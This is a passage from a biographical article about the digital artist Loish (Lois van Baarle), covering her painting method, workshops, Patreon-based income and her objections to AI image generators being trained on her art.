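She then cleans up the picture with a technique she calls "sculpting with color". She picks up a colour from the painting with the eyedropper tool, paints with it, and repeats this until the rough patches become smooth forms. Where two patches meet at a hard edge, a painter can pick up an in-between colour and brush it over the join. As a teenager she blended her pictures with the smudge tool, but in this technique she blends with brushstrokes.

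Her files still end up with a huge number of layers, because she also uses the layers as a timeline. She starts a new layer whenever she makes a significant change, and can switch it on and off to see whether the picture has improved. If it hasn't, she can go back a step. This makes up for some of the flexibility she loses by merging early.

She does these paintings mostly from imagination and uses reference images to improve the details near the end. She finds that relying too heavily on one photograph makes the result less stylised. She also starts with a large canvas, at least A3 at print resolution, which is useful because she sells prints, and shrinks the picture for the web.

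A detailed painting takes Van Baarle 10 to 20 hours on average. She works in sessions of three to five hours because her concentration runs out after that. A quick sketch takes one to three hours. She draws about two to four times a week, so a detailed painting would take from a few days to about three weeks if she worked on nothing else.

### Workshops, talks and free lessons

Van Baarle was talking publicly about her work before the books came out. The *My art journey* section of her FAQ lists interviews from 2014 and 2015 with the online art teachers Sycra and Chris Oatley. According to 3dtotal, she told the interview series Art Side of Life about overcoming her fear of giving workshops and how much she had come to enjoy them.

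Playgrounds has included her in its line-up since 2017, when it held its first Art Department event, and reports that her workshops sold out within hours. The repeat invitations suggest that the demand was real, although an organiser has good reason to advertise full rooms. She appeared at its sold-out In Motion event in London in October 2025. Playgrounds' *Bringing Your Sketch to Life with Loish* describes her session there as a Photoshop demonstration of how colouring and painting can make a sketch look more alive. She also held two half-hour book signings.

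She spoke at Vertex in 2020, where Creative Bloq saw crowds of fans queue to meet her, and returned for the online edition in 2021 with her talk on social media. The October 2022 schedule for LightBox Expo, an annual convention for artists in California, lists her in four sessions. She gave a solo talk on balancing creativity with rest, joined a panel on mental health and social media, and sat on a DeviantArt panel about changes in digital art, including the debate over AI. In the remaining session, the only one focused on how she makes a picture, she answered questions about a piece that the makers of the drawing app Procreate had commissioned.

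Van Baarle, who developed tendonitis while working for clients, now regularly discusses artists' health. In the advice section of her current FAQ, she explains that stress made her squeeze the pen too hard, sit badly and ignore breaks. She recommends a steady routine, software that forces the user to pause, and a visit to a doctor or physical therapist for anyone in pain. She also advises against drawing every day, although she improved fastest in high school, when she did. Her advice seems better suited to sustaining a career for decades than to learning as quickly as possible.

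Some of her teaching is through schools and magazines. Syn Studio's *Digital Painting Demo with Loish* reports that she gave an online demonstration to students on the Canadian school's concept art diploma. In February 2023, she was guest editor of *ImagineFX*. The issue in which Hatton interviewed her also included her workshop on choosing an eye-catching colour scheme for a character. It isn't clear how much of the rest of the issue she shaped.

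Loish's Digital Art School is a free library of downloads that comes with her newsletter. It is for people who don't know where to start, and nobody marks their work. It contains the brushes she uses most often, colour palettes, step-by-step guides, and videos on sketching, choosing colours and working in Procreate. It also includes a gesture-drawing challenge with reference images, and worksheets to help artists develop a healthier attitude towards their own work.

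Van Baarle doesn't offer mentoring, internships or personal portfolio reviews, but followers who join her Patreon can get some quick feedback from her on their drawings.

### Patreon and present income

People had long been telling van Baarle to try Patreon before she did. She told Creative Bloq that she had doubted she would have the time, and that client work had seemed safer because the client agreed a fee and paid it once she had made the picture. Asking followers for support felt much more personal, and she couldn't know whether they would be happy with what they got.

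Van Baarle joined Patreon partly because she could ask for just $5 a month, which meant she "didn’t have to make an insane amount of stuff" in return. She scheduled time for Patreon as she would for a client, and in 2020 she set aside two weeks of every month for it. She spent the rest on events and some client work.

Van Baarle launched her Patreon page shortly before Vertex 2020, though neither she nor Creative Bloq gives an exact date. By the time of the event, she had more than 1,200 patrons. If each paid $5 a month, they brought in at least $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year, before Patreon's fees and tax, which was a solid base for a freelancer. She had 1.8 million Instagram followers at the time, or roughly 1,500 for every patron.

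It is unclear whether the number of patrons has grown. Creative Bloq changed "over 1,200 patrons" to "hundreds of patrons" when it reissued the interview in 2021, which could reflect a fall or just looser wording. Van Baarle's description of her Patreon gives no current figure.

In 2026, van Baarle offers two paid memberships. Spark still costs $5 a month and includes the newest tutorial and five essential older ones. Flame costs $10 a month and includes the full collection of over 50 tutorials, as well as a monthly drawing challenge. Participants share their results on a Discord server, and at the end of the month she posts a video looking at their drawings and discussing common mistakes. All patrons can watch videos of her painting process and see new art before anyone else. A free membership offers occasional posts.

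Her Patreon page has become much more like a course since it began. In 2020 she described her work there as making art and said she was only just getting into process videos. Now she releases a 35 to 50 minute tutorial every month on a subject such as inking or rendering, with a cheat sheet on the same material. At one a month, 50 tutorials take a little over four years, so the monthly series probably started in 2021 or 2022. The series may also have eased her original worry, because patrons now get something definite for their money each month, much as her clients did.

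Another advantage of tutorials over client work is that she can keep selling them. A new Flame member pays partly for videos she made years ago, and people who don't want a subscription can buy them individually from her tutorial shop. She told Patreon in 2020 that she would rather work on her own art, then record the process, turn it into a tutorial or put it in a book. One painting can therefore earn money in several ways, whereas a client usually pays once and may never let her show the result.

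Van Baarle lists her current sources of income on her site as Patreon, her art books, prints and limited-release products, without saying how much she earns from each. In *Permission & how to contact me*, she directs buyers of prints and merchandise to Loish.Shop, which sells each product for a limited time only. An apparently older version of the FAQ also mentions the print shop INPRNT. She also considers requests from companies to license her art.

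Van Baarle advises other artists to diversify their income, and she has four sources herself, but all four depend largely on the same followers. She now relies less on clients and more on reaching her audience, and anyone who misses the announcement of a limited release can't buy it later. This helps to explain why she now puts so much effort into her newsletter.

### Copied merchandise and image generators

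Posting so much art online also makes it easy to copy. Van Baarle writes that people have printed her work on clothing, phone cases and book covers without permission. She says the only sure way to prevent this is never to show anyone your art. When it happens, she recommends sending a takedown notice under US copyright law and, if necessary, a lawyer's letter, which usually works.

In December 2022, while artists were protesting against AI images on ArtStation, van Baarle posted a statement on Facebook about image generators, AI programs trained on huge numbers of existing images to make pictures from written requests. Xquissive's *Artists are making a statement against AI art* (2022) quotes much of it. She objected that companies had trained their generators on her work without her consent and paid her nothing, although they charged for the generators. She noted that Stability, the company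 behind one of them, had used only royalty-free music for its music generator. She said she would oppose AI art until there was an ethically sourced dataset that compensated artists. In a tweet later that month, reproduced in Cutwell's *Too dangerous to live, too unregulated to die* (2022), she praised Kickstarter for removing an image-generator project.

In her current FAQ, she calls such use of her work "a blatant breach of my copyright", though she acknowledges that some people see a legal grey area. She lets other artists borrow her style if they credit her and link to the picture they used. Reece, in *Loish on AI art*, quotes her argument that an artist looks for inspiration, while a generator takes in her actual pictures and has "no inherent sense of what is respectful to artists". Midlibrary, a catalogue of styles for the generator Midjourney, has an entry under her name.

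People who consider training fair use (copying that US law allows without permission) argue that a model learns from pictures and doesn't keep a collection of them. Danny O'Brien, quoted by Willison (2022), similarly wrote that a 4.2-gigabyte file can't be a "heist" of every artwork on the internet and is a summary of art that everyone should be able to use. The file's small size weakens van Baarle's claim that her art is "literally integrated" into the generators, but her complaint about consent and payment still applies because developers had to copy the pictures to train the model.
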